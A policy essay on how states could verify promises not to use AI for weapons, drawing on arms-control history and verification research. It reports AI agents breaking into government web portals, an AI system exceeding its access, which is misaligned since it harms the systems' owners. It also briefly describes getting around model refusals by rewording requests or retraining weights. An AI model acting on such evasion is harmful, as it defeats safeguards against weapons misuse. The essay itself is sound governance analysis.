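# Verifying that states are not using AI for military or weapons threats: technical options and their limits

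## What states would have to prove, and why it is being asked now

Since 2024 the United States and China have begun promising each other restraint in using artificial intelligence (AI) for war and weapons. The latest promise came on 19 November 2026, when President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how it would verify that the other was keeping its word. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state keeps an agreed rule, and judging that evidence. Inspectors have done this for decades with missiles, reactors and chemical plants. AI is harder to inspect, and the promises made so far are too vague for an inspector to know what to check.

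### The Shenzhen understanding

Most of what the public knows about the promise comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described it to the broadcaster CNBC the day after the meeting. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him wording the promise in several ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Taken literally, that covers a supply order as well as a missile launch. In the same sentence he narrowed it to "major military actions", and later he spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If a general ordered an operation and the army let software pick the targets, it would break the first version of the promise but might well keep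 the last. It is also unclear what "involved" would mean in a command post with seconds to decide.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent did not mention monitoring in his reported remarks.

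The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it always under human control; the fullest version of the quotation is in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, from Brazil's Veja. Xi had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September, when he called for AI development to stay "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*. The phrase therefore looks like a standing formula of his, and it is weak evidence that Beijing accepted a new military rule in November. The Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent, since leaders do agree to things in private that neither side writes down. But if Beijing were accused of breaking a promise, it could answer, from the words Xinhua quoted,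 that it had promised nothing about military operations.

The Chinese and American militaries are meanwhile both moving towards what the promise would restrain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

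### How the two governments got here

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, which describes an exchange of views on risks and governance and names officials from foreign affairs, science, industry and commerce, but none from either defence ministry. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put the Lima statement in writing, but it too came with no means of checking, and it covered a single decision that very few people in either country can take. The Shenzhen promise is much broader, covering decisions that thousands of officers take, but it rests on a television interview.

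Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 came between the two. The White House then announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and, separately, a channel through which each side could alert the other to serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would share or when the channel would start working. Arms controllers call this a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces suspicion without proving compliance. Washington can use a hotline to ask Beijing about a strange event, but not to verify the answer.

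The White House had scheduled the next exchange for no later than November. The leaders met that month and discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials also held a working session of the new dialogue, or what any such session produced. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of the dialogue's content as yet to come, saying he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the day of the summit, Veja reported that the details of the incident channel would be settled in the following days. Bessent's oral account is therefore the only product of November that anyone has described in public.

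It is also uncertain how much checking Washington would accept. Frudd reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, then told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable regulations". Neither statement clearly commits him to accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

### The proposed ban on AI for biological weapons

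A second possible rule would ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said he hoped Trump and Xi would agree to such a ban at their meeting that month, according to a news report quoted in *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to him. In the same report he called a joint speed limit on AI progress the longer-term aim, but thought it would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to move ahead. On 23 September he asked the UN Security Council to begin with limited agreements such as this ban (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*).

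The proposal was a departure for Amodei. In June, he had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and for compulsory testing of powerful models for biological and other risks. He did not propose a ban with Beijing. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" but still called for restrictions on chip sales to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

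Amodei argues that Beijing might agree anyway because it shares the interest. He told CBS News that even the Chinese do not want AI-aided bioterrorism, as Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reports in Turkish. A shared interest in stopping terrorists is plausible, but it helps much less with a government that wants such weapons for itself, and the two problems call for different checks. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* describes a joint call in June by Amodei and the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI for laws to stop people making bioweapons with AI. A government can impose such laws on companies at home. Companies can also monitor their own customers. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked several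 accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. But no company can monitor a state laboratory that runs its own model on its own machines.

James Lewis, a technology-policy fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks the idea is premature. In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that AI is not itself a weapon and that states would do better to amend existing agreements, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans biological weapons. He also points to the problem of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military purposes. Earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological agents. Lewis may be right that a separate AI treaty is unnecessary, but if an amended convention mentioned AI, somebody would still have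 to find out what the AI was doing.

### What inspectors would be looking at

Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as a satellite photograph of a new data centre. Verification also includes judging whether that evidence, together with everything else known about the state, amounts to a breach. States can do some monitoring without the other side's permission or help, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which treaties call national technical means. The rest requires the inspected state to let someone in or hand something over.

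An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Training is the computation that produces or alters the weights, and inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both use compute, the processing capacity that comes mostly from specialised chips. Outsiders have some chance of noticing when a state trains a leading model from scratch, because this occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months, in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Forbidden inference can be harder to detect, because it may involve only asking an existing model a few hundred questions about a virus, which takes a tiny fraction of that hardware.

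Developers also differ in whether they publish a model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas the weights of a closed model stay with its owner, whether a company or a government. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, worry about Chinese open-weight models and cite an evaluation in which one of them, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do. The owner of a closed model could in principle account for every use of it, but has strong commercial and military reasons to keep everyone else, including inspectors, away from it.

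### Whose conduct a state can answer for

"China" and "the United States" each refer to many separate actors. A government commands its armed forces and can order them to open a facility or produce records. It also runs its weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, though it may hide them even from most of its own officials. It has less control over private companies. It can license, inspect and prosecute them and still not know what their systems have done. Veja reports that in 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, broke into an Australian government portal and several US government pages. If the Australian government sees only the network traffic, it has trouble telling an American company's accident from a US government operation. A state has even less control over criminal and terrorist groups on its territory, which it can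 pursue but cannot vouch for.

Checking a state's own territory would not be enough either, because Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres in third countries. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop them. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip* lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the places where shipments now need a licence. If a Chinese state laboratory rented chips in Malaysia through a private firm, the Malaysian government could open the building to inspectors, while Beijing would control the tenant. A promise between Washington and Beijing would not give either of them access to the building.

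A government can honestly promise only that the bodies it controls will obey the rule and that it will make reasonable efforts to police others. These two obligations need different evidence. A stranger abroad could misuse an open-weight model and cause a disaster without the state where its developers work having breached either obligation.

### Proving a negative

*Silly* is rude about Amodei's hope but rightly asks how anyone would detect a violation before the result was used against them. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and instruments could detect that in the 1950s. Careful AI researchers, by contrast, work on machines cut off from outside networks, which contains the AI but also prevents outsiders from observing the work.

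Verification is difficult partly because a state that promises not to use AI for some purpose has to show that no organisation it controls has used it that way, on any computer. No number of clean inspections can prove this, though one documented violation would disprove it. Suppose a country has a hundred data centres able to run a large model, and forbidden work goes on in one of them. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a one-in-ten chance of entering the right building, and no chance if the government has left it off the list they choose from.

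Older agreements also required states to prove negatives, such as having no missiles above a permitted number. Missile limits were easier to check because a missile takes up room, comes out of a factory and cannot be in two places at once. An AI model's weights are stored in files that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government deleted a model in front of inspectors, they could confirm only that one copy was gone, and the government could still have others.

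An inspector who found every copy of a model would still have to establish how it was used, because the promises concern use. The same weights on the same chips might help with a vaccine or a pathogen, and the machines would look identical in both cases. The uses differ in the questions people ask the model, the answers they get and what they do with those answers. The inspected state holds most of the records of this and can erase or forge them. It also has legitimate reasons to refuse to show them. For example, to prove that software does not choose its targets, an army would have to reveal much of its command system to a military rival.

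Negotiators can partly avoid the problem of proving a negative by asking a state for positive statements it can support, such as which jobs the chips in a given building ran during March. Such a statement can be tested, but it covers only the chips it names, and a government with something to hide would do that work on other chips.

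## Turning a promise into a rule that can be checked

An inspector could not apply "no AI for weapons" as a rule. It could cover a missile factory that uses AI to schedule deliveries, or a weapons engineer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, so negotiators would first have to say which uses they meant. A harder problem is that the promise is partly about what people intend. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues leave agreements about intent out of their survey of what states could verify, because outsiders can observe only actions and their results. They acknowledge that declarations of intent help to build norms, but inspectors need a narrower obligation that a state keeps or breaks through actions they can observe.

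### Four kinds of rule

A rule about purpose forbids certain uses of AI, such as a state body using it to design a weapon. A rule about capability forbids certain kinds of model regardless of their intended use, such as models that can plan the making of a dangerous virus. A rule about computation limits the work that chips do. It could ban undeclared training runs that exceed a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A rule about safeguards requires certain models to refuse certain requests.

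Negotiators can ask three questions about each proposed rule. Would a breach leave a trace that outsiders could observe? Could they tell that trace from lawful activity? What secrets would the inspected state give up?

| Rule | Does a breach leave a trace? | Can inspectors tell it from lawful activity? | What does the check expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: no weapons design with AI | Mostly in questions, answers and laboratory notes, which the state holds and can erase | Rarely, since defensive and offensive research produce similar records | Research files and the work of weapons laboratories |
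| Capability: no model able to do X | Yes, if inspectors can test the model; a hidden copy leaves almost none | Often, once negotiators agree on a test and a pass mark | The model's strengths and weaknesses, and perhaps its weights |
| Computation: no undeclared training run above a threshold | Yes for a large run, which needs many chips and much electricity | By size, yes; by aim, no | Chip locations, training methods and customers' jobs |
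| Safeguards: certain models must refuse certain requests | Yes, when a model answers a request it should refuse | Yes for the copy under test, no for other copies | Little for a public model, a great deal for a secret one |

The rule about purpose is closest to what governments fear, but it does worst on all three questions. Requiring records is one way to improve it. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, recommends that states keep inventories of the models in their military systems, with logs and a history of changes. She recommends this mainly as good practice, and accepts that military AI may not allow the intrusive inspection used in the nuclear field. Still, a state can visibly break a duty to keep logs, unlike a duty to have peaceful intentions.

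A rule that strictly bans a capability would also prevent some lawful uses, because the same model may help develop a vaccine or a pathogen.

Rules on safeguards are easy to test but also easy to get round. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that people can fairly easily word a request to get an answer the model's developer tried to block. A government that holds the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

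### Why a state might refuse a fair inspection

The last column of the table matters most to political scientists who study why arms control fails. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is what a state reveals by letting itself be checked.

1. Two rivals would both save money by agreeing not to arm, but either might gain by arming in secret.
2. An agreement therefore holds only if each has a good enough chance of catching the other.
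3. Where spies and satellites don't provide that chance, the suspected state has to open itself to monitoring.
4. Monitoring also shows the rival things outside the agreement, such as where the state is weak.
5. If it shows too much, the rival does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, and the suspected state, foreseeing this, refuses.

No agreement is possible when deterring cheating would require more openness than would be safe. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

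They express the need to catch cheating as an inequality. Suppose a cheating state has a chance λ of getting its weapon in a given period, and its rival has a chance τ of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs k. Success is worth G more to the cheat than punishment would be. S is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. Cheating does not pay if

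δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With S at 10, G at 50, k at 1 and no discounting, the rival needs about a one-in-three chance of detecting the attempt if λ is 0.1, and nearly a nine-in-ten chance if λ is 0.2. So the faster a state could cheat successfully, the more closely its rival has to watch.

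A laboratory that already has a capable model can break a rule on AI within an afternoon by switching from permitted questions to forbidden ones. Turning a design into a weapon takes further laboratory work, which gives the other side some time to respond. Inspections also expose more than they did with missiles, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Even without copying anything, inspectors who read through the jobs in a military data centre could learn what the host's planners worry about.

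The historical evidence for the trade-off is good, though Coe and Vaynman selected the cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They attribute this to the office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarding Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the Americans trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, by contrast, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it has been the main reason for failure.

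Detection need not be perfect. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring exposed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always find a workable agreement at some level short of certainty. Agreement therefore depends on how much else a check exposes, and engineers can sometimes reduce that. When the superpowers negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a factory-gate sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The equivalent for AI would be a system that showed inspectors only whether a computing job had obeyed the rule. Harack and colleagues think engineers could approximate this but admit that no version will be perfect. They also advise governments to stop putting AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, a cheaper step that requires no new technology.

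The other obvious remedy is a neutral inspectorate, but it works only if both sides trust it. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, and China probably remembers this.

How severe the trade-off seems to the people deciding also depends on more than technology. Soviet leaders accepted missile inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than protecting secrets. Vaynman has since argued in a book on arms control between adversaries that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead a state to take a calculated risk on intensive verification it would earlier have avoided.

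### When military and civilian uses look alike

A related argument explains why some technologies suffer from this trade-off more than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the observation that almost all technology is dual-use, and yet states have managed to limit some of it. They think two properties make the difference. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish the military use from the civilian. The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The argument then goes:

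1. To enforce a limit on the military use of a technology, states must be able to tell it from the civilian use.
2. The more alike the two uses look, the closer inspectors must get.
3. The more widely a country uses the technology, the more a close look reveals about everything else it does.
4. When the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, an inspection close enough to catch a breach gives away more than the agreement is worth.
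5. AI is such a technology, or soon will be.

They conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

To test the general claim, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. Five fell into what they call the dead zone, where the uses look alike and integration is high: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, for example, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the Shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to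 prove it.

Nuclear technology had only one of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks much like one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States could accept these inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and an inspector in one learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

The argument is persuasive about AI in general, but its evidence is thinner than the confident conclusion suggests. AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, and their conclusion describes AI as an "enabling technology". The exclusion was sensible, because states had little to gain from limiting such technologies, and the lack of agreements would have made the theory look better supported than it was. But it also means the data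 can't show directly what happens when states badly want to limit an enabling technology.

States can also change how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In 1964, Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were at well-known launch centres, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success mainly to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit it to the separation of rockets from missiles, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described the two diverging. If satellites made the difference, governments must wait for better instruments to verify limits on AI, but if separation did, they could start now by keeping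 military and civilian AI in different buildings, although a model's weights are much easier to move than a missile.

Another option, which Vaynman and Volpe suggest, is to regulate what states do with AI rather than the technology itself. Other states would watch for the effects of forbidden actions. The drawback, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that nobody can respond until the damage is done. That might be tolerable for an unlawful drone strike, but not for the release of a new pathogen.

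### Rules about computations

Another answer is to look for a part of AI that lies outside the dead zone. Harack and colleagues treat much of verification as showing that computations followed agreed rules. A state can record the parts of a computing job, including the program, the data, the starting weights, the number of operations and the result. A computational rule is a condition on those parts, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a ban on training data that contains any virus sequence on an agreed list. The state declares what its chips did. Inspectors can test the declaration without establishing why the state ran the job, for example by repeating a sample of the work on chips they trust.

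Checking how a state uses its AI chips is more promising than checking its data or algorithms, because chips are physical, specialised and limited in number. Every chip-hour that inspectors account for is one that the state did not spend on something else. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even then. These are informed forecasts, but no rival states have tried such a system.

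Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a rule of this kind with numerical limits. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep, outside a monitored facility, more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper threshold. They would reach the lower one in about two weeks, so even this limit leaves room for small violations.

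The accounting also has to be very thorough. If a country owns a million such chips and inspectors account for 99 per cent of their working time, the remaining 1 per cent amounts to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations over a year, enough for more than 150 training runs at the forbidden size.

Even if inspectors managed this, they would have verified a rule about the size of training runs, when the original promise was about weapons. Such a rule would restrict some harmless models and could miss some military ones. A large model for medicine or weather forecasting would need permission or fall under the ban, though nobody objects to it. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem in the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would no longer have had to tell a tractor factory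 from a tank factory, but every country would have had to give up tractors.

Forbidden work can also require little computation. A model with a trillion weights performs roughly two trillion operations for each word or part of a word it handles. A thousand conversations of ten thousand words each would use about 2 × 10^19 operations. That is one five-hundredth of the lower threshold, and the threshold applies only to training. Scher and colleagues chose their limits to prevent AI far more capable than people. The scale of training is a plausible proxy for that capability, but a much weaker one for whether somebody is designing a weapon.

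A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties revise the thresholds and would restrict some research into better algorithms. But enforcing that restriction means checking what researchers are thinking about, which brings back most of the difficulty that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

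### A ban on pathogen design, rewritten

For example, the proposed ban on AI for biological weapons could read "no state shall use AI to design a pathogen for use as a weapon". Negotiators could turn this ban into four duties, one for each kind of rule. The details below are illustrative.

To deal with purpose, each state would list the laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and that it runs or funds. Those laboratories would log every use of AI in biological design, and inspectors would read a sample of the logs. The inspectors would miss a scientist who used AI on a private computer and brought only the finished design to work.

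A rule on capability would require state bodies and licensed companies to submit any model with specialised biological training for testing before they used it. Testers would give the model harmless tasks about as difficult as pathogen design, and a model that scored above a set threshold could run only at declared sites. The test would miss two models that each scored below the threshold but succeeded when used together, with one proposing changes to a virus and the other predicting which changes would work.

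The rule on computation would require declaring every training run above 10^22 FLOP that used genetic sequences. A laboratory could avoid having to declare by downloading an open-weight model and training it further on viral data, using perhaps a hundredth of that computation.

Finally, companies that offer models to the public would have to make those models refuse an agreed list of requests, and inspectors could test this by posing as ordinary customers. These tests would not show whether a state laboratory had retrained a private copy of the same model to stop refusing.

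A single operation could exploit several of these gaps. A government could set up a laboratory, leave it off the list, download an open-weight model, retrain it on a few chips and use it offline. This would violate its duties to list the laboratory and submit the model for testing, but inspectors who didn't know the laboratory existed would have no opportunity to discover either violation.

Negotiators should therefore keep the original ban in the treaty alongside the duties, even though nobody can check compliance with it directly. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, while inspectors check what happens to nuclear material. If a defector later revealed the hidden laboratory, the other side could accuse the government of breaking the ban itself, however many inspections it had passed.

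## What earlier arms-control inspections could and could not establish

The negotiators of earlier treaties also knew that a determined government could evade their rules. They had to settle how many visits were enough, what inspectors could look at and what the host was allowed to cover. Inspectors were generally good at checking what a government had declared and much worse at finding what it had left out.

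### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Soviet scientists had taken part in the technical study for it and agreed to a monitoring system, according to the former American diplomat James Goodby. Underground tests were hard to monitor because a small one shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that the American government believed the Soviets could hide explosions below five kilotons. An on-site inspection meant following up a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph", as an American participant recalled in an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of US diplomacy.

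In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets spoke of two or three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three would amount to spying. The two sides also disagreed about what the Americans had offered. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the diplomatic record, describes informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets believed afterward that Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide backed him.

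According to an essay on AI monitoring in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, neither figure, three inspections or seven, came from a seismologist. Each government was judging how much uncertainty it could tolerate. If seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a bomb, inspectors choosing at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. Starting with the most suspicious tremors would improve those odds, but science could not establish that seven visits were enough and three too few.

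Khrushchev also took up the idea of automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. President John F. Kennedy answered that two or three would be far too few. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned that the boxes could not replace inspections because the Americans knew so little about Soviet earthquakes. Monitoring devices in data centres would have a similar problem at first, since inspectors cannot recognise abnormal computing patterns until they know the normal ones.

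On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In August, the month the treaty was signed, American agencies began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. An AI rule that covered only what outsiders can see, such as the largest training runs, would be easier to agree on for the same reason, but it would likewise push the forbidden work into smaller runs.

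### Neutrons from a sealed canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviets intended to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

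Accounts differ on how alike the two missiles were. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call them "externally identical", while The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes the SS-25 as slightly larger. The official American history of the inspections, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, does not call them identical. It explains that the canister could conceal which missile was inside, and that American negotiators relied on the number of warheads, which was one for the SS-25 and three for the SS-20. This is the better account, and it makes the worry easier to understand, because a canister built for the larger missile has room for the smaller one.

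Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through a canister wall. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark neutron readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and the Soviet escorts confirmed them. At a converted base, inspectors took readings outside each canister while the Soviets watched. If the result was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever its reading.

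A tolerance of 50 per cent was enough because three similar warheads emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one. Inspectors could therefore tell them apart with a crude instrument, and the Americans learned very little from it about how the warheads worked. An SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed the neutron test, but the random opening gave some protection against that.

Under the INF Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, with at most ten inspectors staying no longer than 24 hours. Both sides used all 60. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* reports that the Soviets eliminated the last of their 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991. Americans also monitored the gates of the Votkinsk factory, which had made the SS-20s. According to The Moscow Times (2015), a dispute over scanning a missile there held up deliveries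 in March 1990, and the Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000. Delays in a data centre would cost far more. If 100,000 chips rent for two dollars an hour each, an inspection that stops them costs the operator $200,000 an hour.

The inspection rights lasted until 2001. According to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019. During those years it had no inspectors in Russia under the treaty. The neutron detector had solved one narrow problem, and only at sites the Soviets had declared, while the Americans still had access to them. There is no equivalent tool for AI, even for a problem that narrow. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards.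 They think attempts to read a model's inner workings are too immature to provide conclusive evidence.

### New START's lists and spot checks

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 until 5 February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. NTI's *The End of New START* lists the treaty's main verification tools, including regular data exchanges, notifications, short-notice inspections and a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that satellites and other national technical means supplied most of the information under such treaties, while inspectors confirmed what the two sides had told each other.

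Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites without them, according to a State Department presentation. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, so a number that was missing from the list or appeared twice would have revealed an error or a lie. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that both sides used all 18 inspections in 2011.

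Satellites can be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile, so New START inspectors chose one missile at a deployed site and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host declared that another object was not nuclear, inspectors could check with a neutron detector of the kind that Sandia National Laboratories built for the treaty.

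Ten such checks a year are much more likely to detect large violations than small ones. If a state secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspectors picking missiles at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year. That chance would fall to about 10 per cent if the state overloaded one missile in a hundred. The treaty's parties could accept this because a few extra warheads hardly alter the balance between two arsenals of 1,550.

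New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In its report on 2024, the State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded that limit by a small number for part of the year. NTI notes that Washington had detected no Russian breakout from the main limits. Without inspectors, American intelligence could apparently rule out a large breach but not a small one.

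In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but the United States never formally accepted. Talks on a successor had not begun by late September 2026 (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

A state can number its AI chips and show them to inspectors, as it can with missile launchers, but the inspectors also have to learn what each launcher carries or what each chip is running. A chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in seconds, whereas putting more warheads on a missile takes a crew and heavy equipment.

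### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

New START did not require either side to prove that the covered objects counted as warheads were real. Neither side had much reason to use fakes, because they would have counted against its warhead limit. A treaty on dismantling warheads would reverse this incentive, since a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors would need to confirm that each warhead was genuine, but a measurement detailed enough to do so could reveal how to build one.

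One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the object and displays only a green or a red light. The host then has to trust that the instrument does not store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged it to show green. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret in the first place. It adapts an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. It works roughly like this:

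1. Inspectors pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile to serve as the reference. A state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies.
2. Out of their sight, the host loads sets of neutron detectors with starting counts. Each count is the amount by which the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead at that point would fall short of an agreed total.
3. The inspectors decide which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. The host therefore cannot prepare a special set to make a dummy pass.
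4. A neutron source shines through each object, and the detectors add the new counts to those already there.

For every detector behind a genuine warhead,

starting count + neutrons passing through = agreed total.

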